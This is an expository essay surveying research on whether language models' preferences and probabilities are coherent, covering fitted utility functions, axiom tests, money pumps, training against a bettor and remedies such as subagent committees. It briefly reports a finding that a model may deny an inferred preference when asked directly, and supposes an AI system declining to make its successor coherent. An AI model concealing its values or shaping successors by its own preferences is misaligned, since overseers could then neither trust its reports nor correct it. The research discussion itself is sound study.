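Small worlds that agree on every shared question are certain to fit a single probability distribution if and only if their overlaps form no cycle, in a precise sense that covers small worlds of any size (Atserias and Kolaitis 2020, *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*). The mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev stated this general result in 1959 and proved it in 1962. If an agent's small worlds have no such cycle and the shared questions are the only logical links between them, the agent can stay coherent by checking only the overlaps, without constructing the grand world.

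These results concern only probabilities. An agent can have correct probabilities and still choose badly, as the students who chose A and D in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment did.

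## Language models' preferences across kinds of question

A language model can also rank the same things differently in different kinds of question. A model that usually picks X when offered X or Y might still put a higher price on Y, name Y in answer to an open question, or give up X when trading on someone's behalf. A utility function that fits its pairwise choices describes only one small world. The prediction that AI agents will maximise expected utility depends on the same function also fitting the model's answers in other formats and what it does when it has something to lose.

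### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the most informative ones. They asked about each selected pair in both orders, several times, and recorded how often the model chose each state.

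They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen so that the following formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x over y 76% of the time.

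The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Preference cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) also found that ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally avoided cycles.

Combining the two orders can hide one kind of incoherence. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so the method treats it as indifferent between all outcomes and finds no contradiction. But a trader could make it accept any swap by listing the swap first. Larger models gave more decisive answers across both orders, so this doesn't explain their results, but they might still have weaker order effects that the averages hide.

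Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utility of a gamble matches its expected utility. The typical error was smaller in more capable models. The test is stricter than the theory in one respect, because an expected-utility maximiser might fail it. The fitted utilities depend on how often a model chooses one outcome over another, and a maximiser that always chose the outcome it preferred would reveal only how it ranks the outcomes.

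In a harder version, the question left out the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. This condition protected an agent from reversing its choices when it moved between coarse and detailed models. Across the language models, the error correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable language models therefore tended to keep coarse and detailed descriptions in better agreement, at least within this format.

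Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and that models resemble expected-utility maximisers more closely as they get larger. If so, models have moved towards what Omohundro predicted, even though they have not inspected or rewritten themselves.

### More of a good thing

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. They took outcomes from the same collection and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. A ladder might run from protecting a small patch of forest to protecting a whole region. They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100.

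They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. As the ladder outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often over the same alternative. The table gives the percentage of these seven-step comparisons in which the model's choice rate never fell.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
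| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The 16 configurations averaged 59.5%. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that coherence does not emerge from scale and that earlier work had overstated it. They acknowledged that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Stronger models have since replaced those in the table.

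Yet a simple formula predicted choices well from the ladder's step and the alternative. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula rated that choice as more likely in the first trial about 92% of the time. When the steps were shuffled, the figure was 66%. A utility function can therefore predict most of a model's choices even if the model often reverses itself between neighbouring steps.

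Only some reversals would let a trader profit. If a model chooses step 4 over some alternative 60% of the time and step 5 only 55% of the time, it fails the test but still usually prefers both steps to the alternative. If the rate for step 5 is 40% instead, the model usually prefers step 4 to the alternative and the alternative to step 5. The models nearly always preferred the higher step when they compared two steps directly, so a preference for step 5 over step 4 would complete a circle like the diner's.

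The test is also too lenient in that a model passes if its choice rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score in the table, but it showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration. The lack of a clear trend could be reasonable if the alternative was much better or much worse than every step. But because a model can pass without one, a high score is weak evidence that it makes fine distinctions.

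Some of the reversals may be random. Ajayi and colleagues doubt this because models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on life and species. But random errors cause more reversals when two options are close in value, and the options in the religious questions may be closer.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for randomness more directly. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every outcome, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this rule significantly on every dataset. The formula Mazeika and colleagues used can accommodate some of these violations because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. If models draw on several rankings, as the title suggests, they resemble an agent with several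 small worlds, and the question may determine which ranking applies.

### Testing the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested each of the four axioms in Bales's version of the argument. For completeness, they reversed the order of two options and checked whether the model kept its choice. For transitivity, they checked whether the model's preferences among three options formed a cycle. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back. For independence, they mixed the same third prospect into both options and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same.

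Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that didn't, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues consider models without reasoning too inconsistent to deploy in economic settings. Ajayi and colleagues mostly found the same pattern, though GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning.

The continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model could therefore pass by calculating that the gamble is worth more than $20 when the chance of $30 exceeds 50%. Passing shows that the model can pursue a goal given in the prompt, but doesn't show that it has the same goal when answering other questions. However, the reasoning models also tended to maximise average winnings in later tasks without this instruction.

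The models' reasoning sometimes suggested that questions about preferences meant little to them. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Shopping with an assigned role

Economists test whether choices fit a utility function by varying prices and budgets. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on each of two days. On day one, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the shopper buys two apples and five pears. On day two, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper buys five apples and two pears. Each day the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for $9, so no utility function that always favours more fruit fits both choices. A common measure of consistency is the fraction to which all budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, and for a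 consistent shopper it is 1.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini 100 series of 25 such decisions in each role.

| Role | Violations | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.916 |
| None, second run | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concluded that specialised roles make a model less rational. But violations were already common without a role, so the roles mainly made them more serious. Wen's exact numbers should be treated with caution. Wen cites a consistency of 0.873 from an earlier experiment on GPT-3.5 by Chen and colleagues as a comparison, but the economist Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chen and colleagues' averages exceeded 0.997.

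Wen compared each role's choices only with that role's other choices. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed during a test because an economist and a biotechnologist might reasonably want different things. The low scores suggest that even a single assigned role may not have a stable utility function.

### The same preference in another format

Mazeika and colleagues directly compared forced choices with open questions in one test. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility fitted to its forced choices. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. This is much better than chance, since there were many paintings to choose from, but the forced choices still failed to predict more than a third of the answers.

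Their most widely cited example also involves two question formats. From GPT-4o's choices between outcomes involving different numbers of deaths or lives saved, they inferred that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright, and they interpret the inferred rate as an implicit value that the denial conceals. But the model may value lives one way in forced choices and another way in direct questions, with neither valuation more real than the other. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know which answer better predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere.

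Even translating a prompt can change a model's preferences. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as a wait. Switching the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. The pattern did not clearly support the explanation that models took the language as a clue to local prices, which might have made the higher amounts sensible.

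These differences don't seem to come from general instability. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, though models with extra training on a narrow task often did. A model can answer the same question the same way twice and still give a conflicting answer when the format changes.

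Andrews calls the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding "contested". The evidence supports the claim that a utility function fits language models' forced choices well, though a detailed test can find exceptions. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the same utilities govern the models' answers in other formats.

### Beliefs that don't explain decisions

Decisions depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and a model's stated beliefs may not be the ones it acts on. Yamin and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite that work among studies that found models' bets inconsistent with their stated beliefs.

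For their study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues developed a test that does not assume which outcomes the model prefers. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated 30% left out. No agent that holds the stated belief, and whose preferences depend only on the decision and the patient's condition, would choose this way.

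Yamin and colleagues gave 200 cases from each of four medical tasks to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for the probability in one session and the decision in another, five times per case. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted the patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, first alone and then together with its decision. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the others.

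Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model shifts towards decisions that are better if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises. Nine combinations clearly showed this shift, and only Llama 4 Scout on childhood fevers clearly did not. The other six results were compatible with the shift. They prove that a model passes both tests if and only if it acts like some near-rational agent that holds the stated beliefs.

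A model that fails may still have coherent beliefs. If its probabilities are 28% for one patient and 32% for another, but it reports 30% for both and acts only above 30%, it will treat the two patients differently despite giving identical reports. A small gap between reports and decisions may therefore come from rounding or careless reporting.

Other tests found a closer match. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success. The standard was fairly undemanding, since it allowed any utility function that rises with profit. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that, in repeated games, models that correctly identified the opponent's strategy in their written reasoning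 usually made better moves. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that writing a model's internal belief about its opponent into the prompt changed its moves considerably.

As with the firewood bets, different pairs of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choice. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) therefore infers a model's utilities from both its actions and its stated probabilities. If the model used a different probability in its decision from the one it stated, the inferred utility will be wrong.

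### From inconsistent answers to money pumps

Andrews credits Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) with observing that models' incoherent probabilities allow Dutch books and their circular preferences allow money pumps. They also discussed preventing this by correcting the models' answers afterwards.

A low rate of cycles gives little protection against someone looking for them. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes, so a rate just under 1% would leave roughly 200,000 cycles. Some would disappear if the model were asked again, but a trader needs only one that the model repeats reliably. KataGo's losses show that an opponent can win by searching for a rare weakness.

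A model's buying and selling prices can make it open to a money pump even if its preferences contain no cycle. Tak and colleagues asked models for the most they would pay for an ordinary object, such as a mug, and the least they would accept to sell it. People usually demand more to sell something than they would pay for it, which may make them miss good trades but prevents anyone from profiting by selling them the mug and buying it back. The models' selling prices, however, were on average below their buying prices. If a model will pay $9 for a mug and sell it for $7, a trader can make $2 each time by selling it the mug and buying it back. The model could prevent this by setting its selling price at or above its buying price, without having to compare mugs with anything but money.

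A money pump might also exploit the way a model discounts future money. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' discounting is closer to hyperbolic, meaning that value falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Suppose a model divides a sum due in n months by 1 + 0.1n. It values $1,000 in 12 months at $455 and $1,200 in 15 months at $480, so it will pay a small fee to exchange the first for the second. A year later, the $1,200 is three months away and worth $923 to the model, so it will pay another fee to have $1,000 immediately. It ends up with the original $1,000, less two fees. The model reverses its preference only if it measures delays afresh from each new date. Mazeika and colleagues compared immediate with delayed sums, so their experiment doesn't show whether models do this.

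In all these examples, the model has to act on its answers when a trade costs it something. The experiments on preferences used hypothetical outcomes, imaginary budgets and questions about prices, so a model lost nothing by giving inconsistent answers. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether an agent spending real money would act on the same utilities.

Andrews also notes that language models appear never to have been tested for whether one probability and one utility function explain their choices under uncertainty. Such a test would have a model divide a budget between tickets that each pay $1 in one kind of weather. Suppose it first has $12, with rain tickets at $1 and dry-weather tickets at $2, and buys two rain tickets and five dry ones. Then, with $120 and the prices reversed, it buys 50 rain tickets and 20 dry ones. The shopping test finds no contradiction,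 because the model could not have afforded the second basket the first time. But unless the model is risk-seeking, its first choice implies a probability of dry weather at least twice that of rain, and its second implies a probability of rain at least twice that of dry weather.

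## Does training pressure make a model's answers agree?

Avoidable losses might push an agent to become coherent even if no theorem shows that it must. This weaker argument appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace. Roughly, the pressure can change an agent only if the agent can detect its inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences.

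An agent that loses money because of its preferences doesn't have to see that as a reason to change them. Yudkowsky's diner lost a penny and ended up with the same slice of pizza, but wanted to make each swap. The diner could conclude that the preferences need fixing, or that losing the penny was fine because each swap was an improvement.

The game-show contestant described earlier couldn't have detected the problem by inspecting its own beliefs, and a language model that answers in separate sessions can't compare its answers. But AI Impacts notes that similar conditions might hold for someone with power over the agent, such as its developer. A developer can collect answers from a thousand sessions and retrain the network that produced them.

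AI Impacts expects an agent under this pressure to stay much as it was, but with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent whose exchange rate varies between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one might settle on 12. It would then waste fewer balls and pursue its existing goals more effectively. AI Impacts concedes that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

### What coherence costs

Bales doubts that such pressure would make an AI system fully coherent, because the benefits of coherence are smaller than they seem. An inconsistency does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means to. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose to fraud, threats or a trader who knows more. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Bales infers that these preferences do the companies little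 harm or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

Coherence also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. The calculations coherence requires may be too long to carry out. And if an AI system trains its own successor, its preferences may give it a reason not to make the successor coherent. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to replace C with A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the trade gives up the better option and wastes the payment.

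Greater intelligence may even make an agent less coherent, because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure on a system to approximate an expected-utility maximiser, mainly in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

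Bales's conclusion is a judgement about systems that nobody has built, and he doesn't measure the drawbacks or benefits. But researchers have begun to measure what it takes to remove one kind of incoherence, by training language models against a bettor.

### Two authors who disagree

A language model first learns by predicting text. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a model can do this perfectly and still give different odds for the same claim when the prompt's style changes.

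Suppose two authors each write half of the training text. One always writes that coffee is good for the heart, and the other always denies it. The first author uses a formal style 80% of the time and a casual one 20% of the time, while the second does the reverse. A formal prompt has an 80% chance of coming from the first author, so a perfectly fitted model gives the claim about coffee a probability of 0.8. When the prompt is casual, it gives the claim 0.2. A bettor can use a formal prompt to sell the model, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, then use a casual prompt to buy it back for 20 cents. The bettor gains 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

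If each author uses their favoured style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the guaranteed profit is ρ per ticket. Training on more text of the same kind would not reduce this profit, because the model already fits the text perfectly.

The model is coherent within each style, since its probabilities for the claim and its denial add up to 1. It resembles the agent that gave a cold-weather ticket one price for heating bills and another for picnics. Goldstein traced incoherence to the way a system picks its words, but here the probabilities themselves differ between styles, regardless of how the system picks words.

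One could reply that the model is not mistaken, because style in the training text is real evidence about who is writing and therefore about what comes next. Dragonevskiy agrees, but points out that people who use the finished model choose their style freely, so their choice is not evidence about coffee. The training does not specify which changes of style leave a question's meaning the same. In effect, the model prices one ticket on what a formal writer would say and another on what a casual writer would say, and the loss arises when someone treats both as tickets on coffee.

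The proof covers only training on text prediction, and developers usually train a model further before releasing it. That later training would have to remove the disagreement for the model's answers to agree, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy, who lists no affiliation, tested this on small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Before training them, Dragonevskiy used Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. The plan was to drop the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model. The medians were between 0 and 0.024, so that condition was met.

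A closer look at the same answers showed larger gaps between formats. A bettor could make an average of 0.15 from the smallest model and 0.064 from the largest by trading each model's answers to yes/no questions in Russian against its answers to true/false questions in English. The proof predicts disagreements of this kind, but this pattern is weak evidence for it because it was found after the fact. Dragonevskiy then set new criteria and began training.

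In the main experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions. Some runs also penalised the model by the profit that the best possible bettor could make by trading on two of its answers at a time. For a statement and its negation, this profit is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. For the same statement in two formats, it is half the difference between the two probabilities.

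With the penalty, the median profit from negations on statements the model had not seen in training was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers no longer tracked the truth, and it answered some reasoning questions no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found that such a model could give every statement a probability of 50%, or give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts. A bettor who trades on pairs of answers can't profit from either pattern.

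Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccuracy, (p − t)², where p is the model's probability for a statement and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. The table compares ten runs that used both penalties with ten that trained only on facts.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
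| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit from chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on reasoning questions | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs with both penalties avoided collapse, and another narrowly missed the cut-off. The accuracy penalty accounts for some of the improvement on negations, since it reduced the median profit to 0.118 without the bettor. But it did not reduce the disagreement between formats, where the profit without the bettor was 0.137.

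Although the bettor never traded on three statements at once during training, the model became more coherent about chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". Dragonevskiy's theory had predicted that training on pairs would not help with larger patterns. In the earlier experiment, coherence on statements joined by "and" did not clearly improve, which fits that prediction.

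Much of the benefit for chains came from preventing the damage done by training on facts alone, which raised the profit from chains more than fivefold. Training for accuracy can therefore make a model less coherent. But Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model to forecast real events made its forecasts more consistent, although the training did not target consistency.

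Part of what the model learned was specific to the wording. In a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the profit from negations fell almost to zero for the phrase used in training. For a new phrase with the same meaning, the profit was 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for models trained without the bettor.

The bettor can learn which bets are sound. In another experiment, a small network divided its budget among four genuine bets and four decoys, whose statements had no real logical connection. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine bets, up from about half. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against the perfect bettor.

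### Coherence through overconfidence

Training was less stable at 7 billion parameters. The profit from negations fell to zero, but one of the four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts. Two changes to the settings avoided this collapse, though Dragonevskiy tried each in only two runs.

The 7-billion-parameter model also exposed a weakness in the measure. Even before this training, it gave most statements a probability close to 0 or 1. Such extreme probabilities can easily look coherent, because 100% for a statement and 0% for its negation add up correctly, so some of the model's apparent coherence was overconfidence. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, was confident about real facts but less so about invented ones. The overconfidence may therefore come from how developers trained the larger model rather than from its size.

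Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in a model with 30 billion parameters. They compared its confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone when it was given the answer to the first. The full question can't be easier than its second step, so the model should never be more confident about the full question than about the second step. When the model stated its confidence, it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, largely because it was nearly certain of everything. When they measured its confidence by how often 16 separate answers agreed, it broke the rule on 31%.

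Matta, Naphade and Zou also trained a model directly on exploitability in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They penalised the model for Dutch books built from four templates. This made its probabilities more coherent than training on accuracy did, even on kinds of questions outside the training data.

These results suggest that a model can gain some coherence with little loss of accuracy. In Dragonevskiy's main experiment, training with the bettor didn't reduce the model's accuracy on facts and reduced its accuracy on reasoning by at most a little. But the bets covered only pairs of simple statements, so the result falls far short of the full immunity that Bales thought would require giving up too much. The training also changed only the model's probabilities, so it did not necessarily give the model preferences over anything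 else.

### Penalties within a role

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes penalties for incoherent preferences as well as incoherent probabilities. Each penalty is based on a theorem that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a probability function, a utility function or both to fit a set of answers. Developers can calculate the penalties without knowing the right answers or deciding what the model should want. For probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit. For shopping decisions, it is 1 minus the measure of consistency that Wen used.

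The penalty for choices under uncertainty comes from a theorem by the economists Echenique and Saito. The penalty would apply to the contradiction in the previous section's example, where a model bought 2 rain tickets and 5 dry ones, then 50 rain tickets and 20 dry ones when the prices were reversed.

Andrews measures this contradiction by multiplying the larger purchase in every comparison by the same fraction and finding the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears. Here that fraction is 0.4, because 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.4 × 50 = 20. The penalty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

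For training, as for testing, Andrews advises developers to keep the model in one role for each batch of questions and to penalise only contradictions within that role. Andrews includes contradictions between answers to different wordings of the same problem, so this training would still target the kind of disagreement Dragonevskiy found.

A model that scored zero in every role would have model-relative coherence, though its probability and utility functions might differ between roles. It could play a cautious pension adviser and a bold day trader and pass both tests. If the two roles managed the same account, someone might still profit by trading with both, so the developer would have to test them together. Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals, and therefore recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other training.

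Developers could also reward a model for its answers to a set of related questions. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were almost perfectly coherent when it received all 14 questions about a share price together. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training on sets could lead a model to take related events into account even when someone asks about only one.

### The cost of checking everything

No batch of questions covers everything a model might be asked, and checking for full coherence quickly becomes impractical as statements are added. The time it takes to find the best Dutch book grows at a manageable rate with the number of events and possible outcomes. But each new yes-or-no statement can double the number of outcomes, so 30 logically independent statements produce more than a billion outcomes.

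Dragonevskiy cites earlier proofs that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to verify. The known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Checks of limited size are much easier. A thousand statements contain about 166 million groups of three, but each group has at most eight possible outcomes, so a computer can check every group. But an agent can pass every check of this kind and still be incoherent, as the agent with three small worlds for a party did when nobody compared all three.

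The same problem can arise in a set of beliefs of any size. Suppose 101 people sit in a circle and each votes yes or no. An agent is certain that each person will vote differently from the next. Any 100 of these beliefs could be true together, but all 101 can't be, because votes can't alternate around a circle with an odd number of people. A bettor who sells the agent a $1 ticket on each belief for $1 collects $101 and pays out at most $100, but selling only 100 of the tickets wouldn't guarantee a profit. The guaranteed profit is less than a cent per dollar staked, so the agent loses little by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

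Bales points out that an agent can maximise expected utility with a reasonable amount of computation if it describes the world coarsely enough. The amount of computation full coherence requires is therefore a reason to use small worlds. The agent can be coherent within each one, but it may have to leave many of the links between them unchecked.

### Bounded gains for efficient traders

A bettor faces the same computational difficulty, and a Dutch book that nobody can find is harmless. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard of coherence that takes this into account. It applies to an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The agent must buy and sell $1 tickets on the statements at prices equal to its probabilities.

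A trader is efficient if it can choose its trades on day n within a time polynomial in n, such as n². On each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the agent if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is an agent that no efficient trader can exploit.

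Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one ticket a day risks 50 cents a day until the statement is proved. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit, so the agent fails the standard. If the agent raises its price to $1 after 1,000 days, this trader makes only $500. The standard permits that loss, and it permits Dutch books too, as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting from them forever.

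Fixing each weakness after someone exploits it may not be enough, because a trader that keeps inventing new tricks still counts as one trader if it can invent them efficiently. The developer of KataGo, a Go program, trained it against one attack after another, but researchers kept finding new ones. If an efficient attacker could win money this way forever while risking a limited amount, KataGo would fail a similar standard. No finite record of games could show whether it fails, because the standard concerns only the long run.

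Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet their standard. The program learns many patterns long before it can prove them. For example, if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, it comes to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. Its probabilities become fully coherent only in the limit of infinite time. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently. The program makes no decisions, so it can meet the standard without a utility function.

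## Avoiding exploitation without a single utility function

Suppose an AI system buys equipment for a bakery and has two models of the business. One describes the baking in detail and the deliveries only roughly, and the other does the reverse. The bakery has room for one large item, and the models give different estimates of what each possible purchase would earn.

| | Old oven | Van | New oven |
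|---|---|---|---|
| Baking model | $10,000 | $7,000 | $11,000 |
| Delivery model | $7,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

The agent uses the delivery model when someone offers it a van and the baking model when someone offers it an oven. It starts with the old oven. A dealer offers it the van for the oven plus $100, and it accepts, because the van is worth $3,000 more than the oven in the delivery model. The dealer then offers the oven back for the van plus another $100, and it accepts again, because the oven is worth $3,000 more than the van in the baking model. It now has the same oven and $200 less, and the dealer can repeat both trades.

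If the agent notices the disagreement, it has at least four ways to stop the dealer, only the first of which gives it a single utility function.

### Four remedies

The agent can merge the models by taking a weighted average of the values they give each item. With equal weights, the old oven and the van are both worth $8,500, so the agent won't pay to swap one for the other. If the baking model has a weight of 60%, the old oven is worth $8,800 and the van $8,200, so the agent will pay up to $600 to exchange the van for the oven, but nothing to swap back. With any fixed weights, each item has only one value, so the dealer can't exploit the agent. The resulting utility function covers only ovens, vans and money, so the merged model is still a small world.

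The agent could instead keep both models and accept a trade only if it is not a loss in either. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes such an agent as a committee of smaller agents, each with its own utility function, that must agree unanimously to any change. The bakery's agent then keeps the old oven or the van, whichever it already has. A series of trades that returned it to the old oven with less money would leave it worse off in both models, so at least one trade would be a loss, and the agent would refuse it.

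No utility function describes this agent. It never swaps the old oven for the van or the van for the old oven, so the two would need equal utility, and so would the van and the new oven. The two ovens would then have equal utility as well, but the agent gladly swaps the old one for the new one. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee can reproduce any preferences over a finite list of options, provided they contain no cycles. One of his examples is a financial market. Nobody can money-pump the market as a whole, but it has no utility function of its own, because its behaviour depends on which traders hold the wealth, which depends on past trades.

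The third remedy is to quote separate buying and selling prices. The agent buys an item for no more than its lower value and sells it for no less than its higher one. For example, if it pays at most $7,000 for a van and sells one for at least $10,000, nobody can profit by selling it a van and buying it back. Economists and statisticians have long studied such incomplete preferences. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that an agent that keeps the other standard axioms but cannot compare some options acts on a set of probability and utility pairs instead of a single pair. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, and show that data on people's choices can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to the 2018 Ohio elections.

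Finally, the agent can choose freely whenever its models disagree but keep a record of what it turns down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the bakery's agent may pay $100 for the van, but it will then refuse to pay another $100 to get the old oven back. That second trade would leave it with the old oven and $200 less, which is worse in both models than keeping the oven from the start.

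### What the remedies cost

Three further offers show the drawbacks of each remedy. The agent starts with the old oven each time, and in the last column it doesn't know that tomorrow's offer is coming.

| Remedy | Pays $500 to upgrade to the new oven | Sells the old oven for $9,000 | Swaps the old oven for the van today, then the van for the new oven tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with equal weights | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
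| Accept only if neither model shows a loss | Yes | No | No |
| Separate buying and selling prices | No | No | No |
| Remember what it turned down | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The upgrade is a gain of $500 in both models, but an agent with separate prices refuses it. It wants $10,000 for the old oven and will pay only $8,000 for the new one, so it would demand $2,000 to accept the upgrade. It could avoid this by pricing the exchange as a whole instead of each item, but it would then be following the committee's rule.

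Refusing to sell for $9,000 is less clearly a mistake. If the two models deserve equal weight, the agent gives up $500 on average by refusing, but if the baking model is right, the merged agent loses $1,000 by selling. The cautious agents pass up some good trades in return for protection against trusting the wrong model.

The clearest waste comes from the pair of swaps. Both models value the new oven at $1,000 more than the old one, but the committee never gets it because it refuses the first swap, which is a loss in the baking model. If the agent knew about both offers, it could treat them as a single trade and accept.

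Merging the models avoids these costs, but the agent has to choose how to weight them. If the models are rival forecasts of the same profits, their past accuracy can help. If they differ because the owner has never decided how important it is for the bakery to reach distant customers, past accuracy can't determine the weights, because choosing them means choosing what to value.

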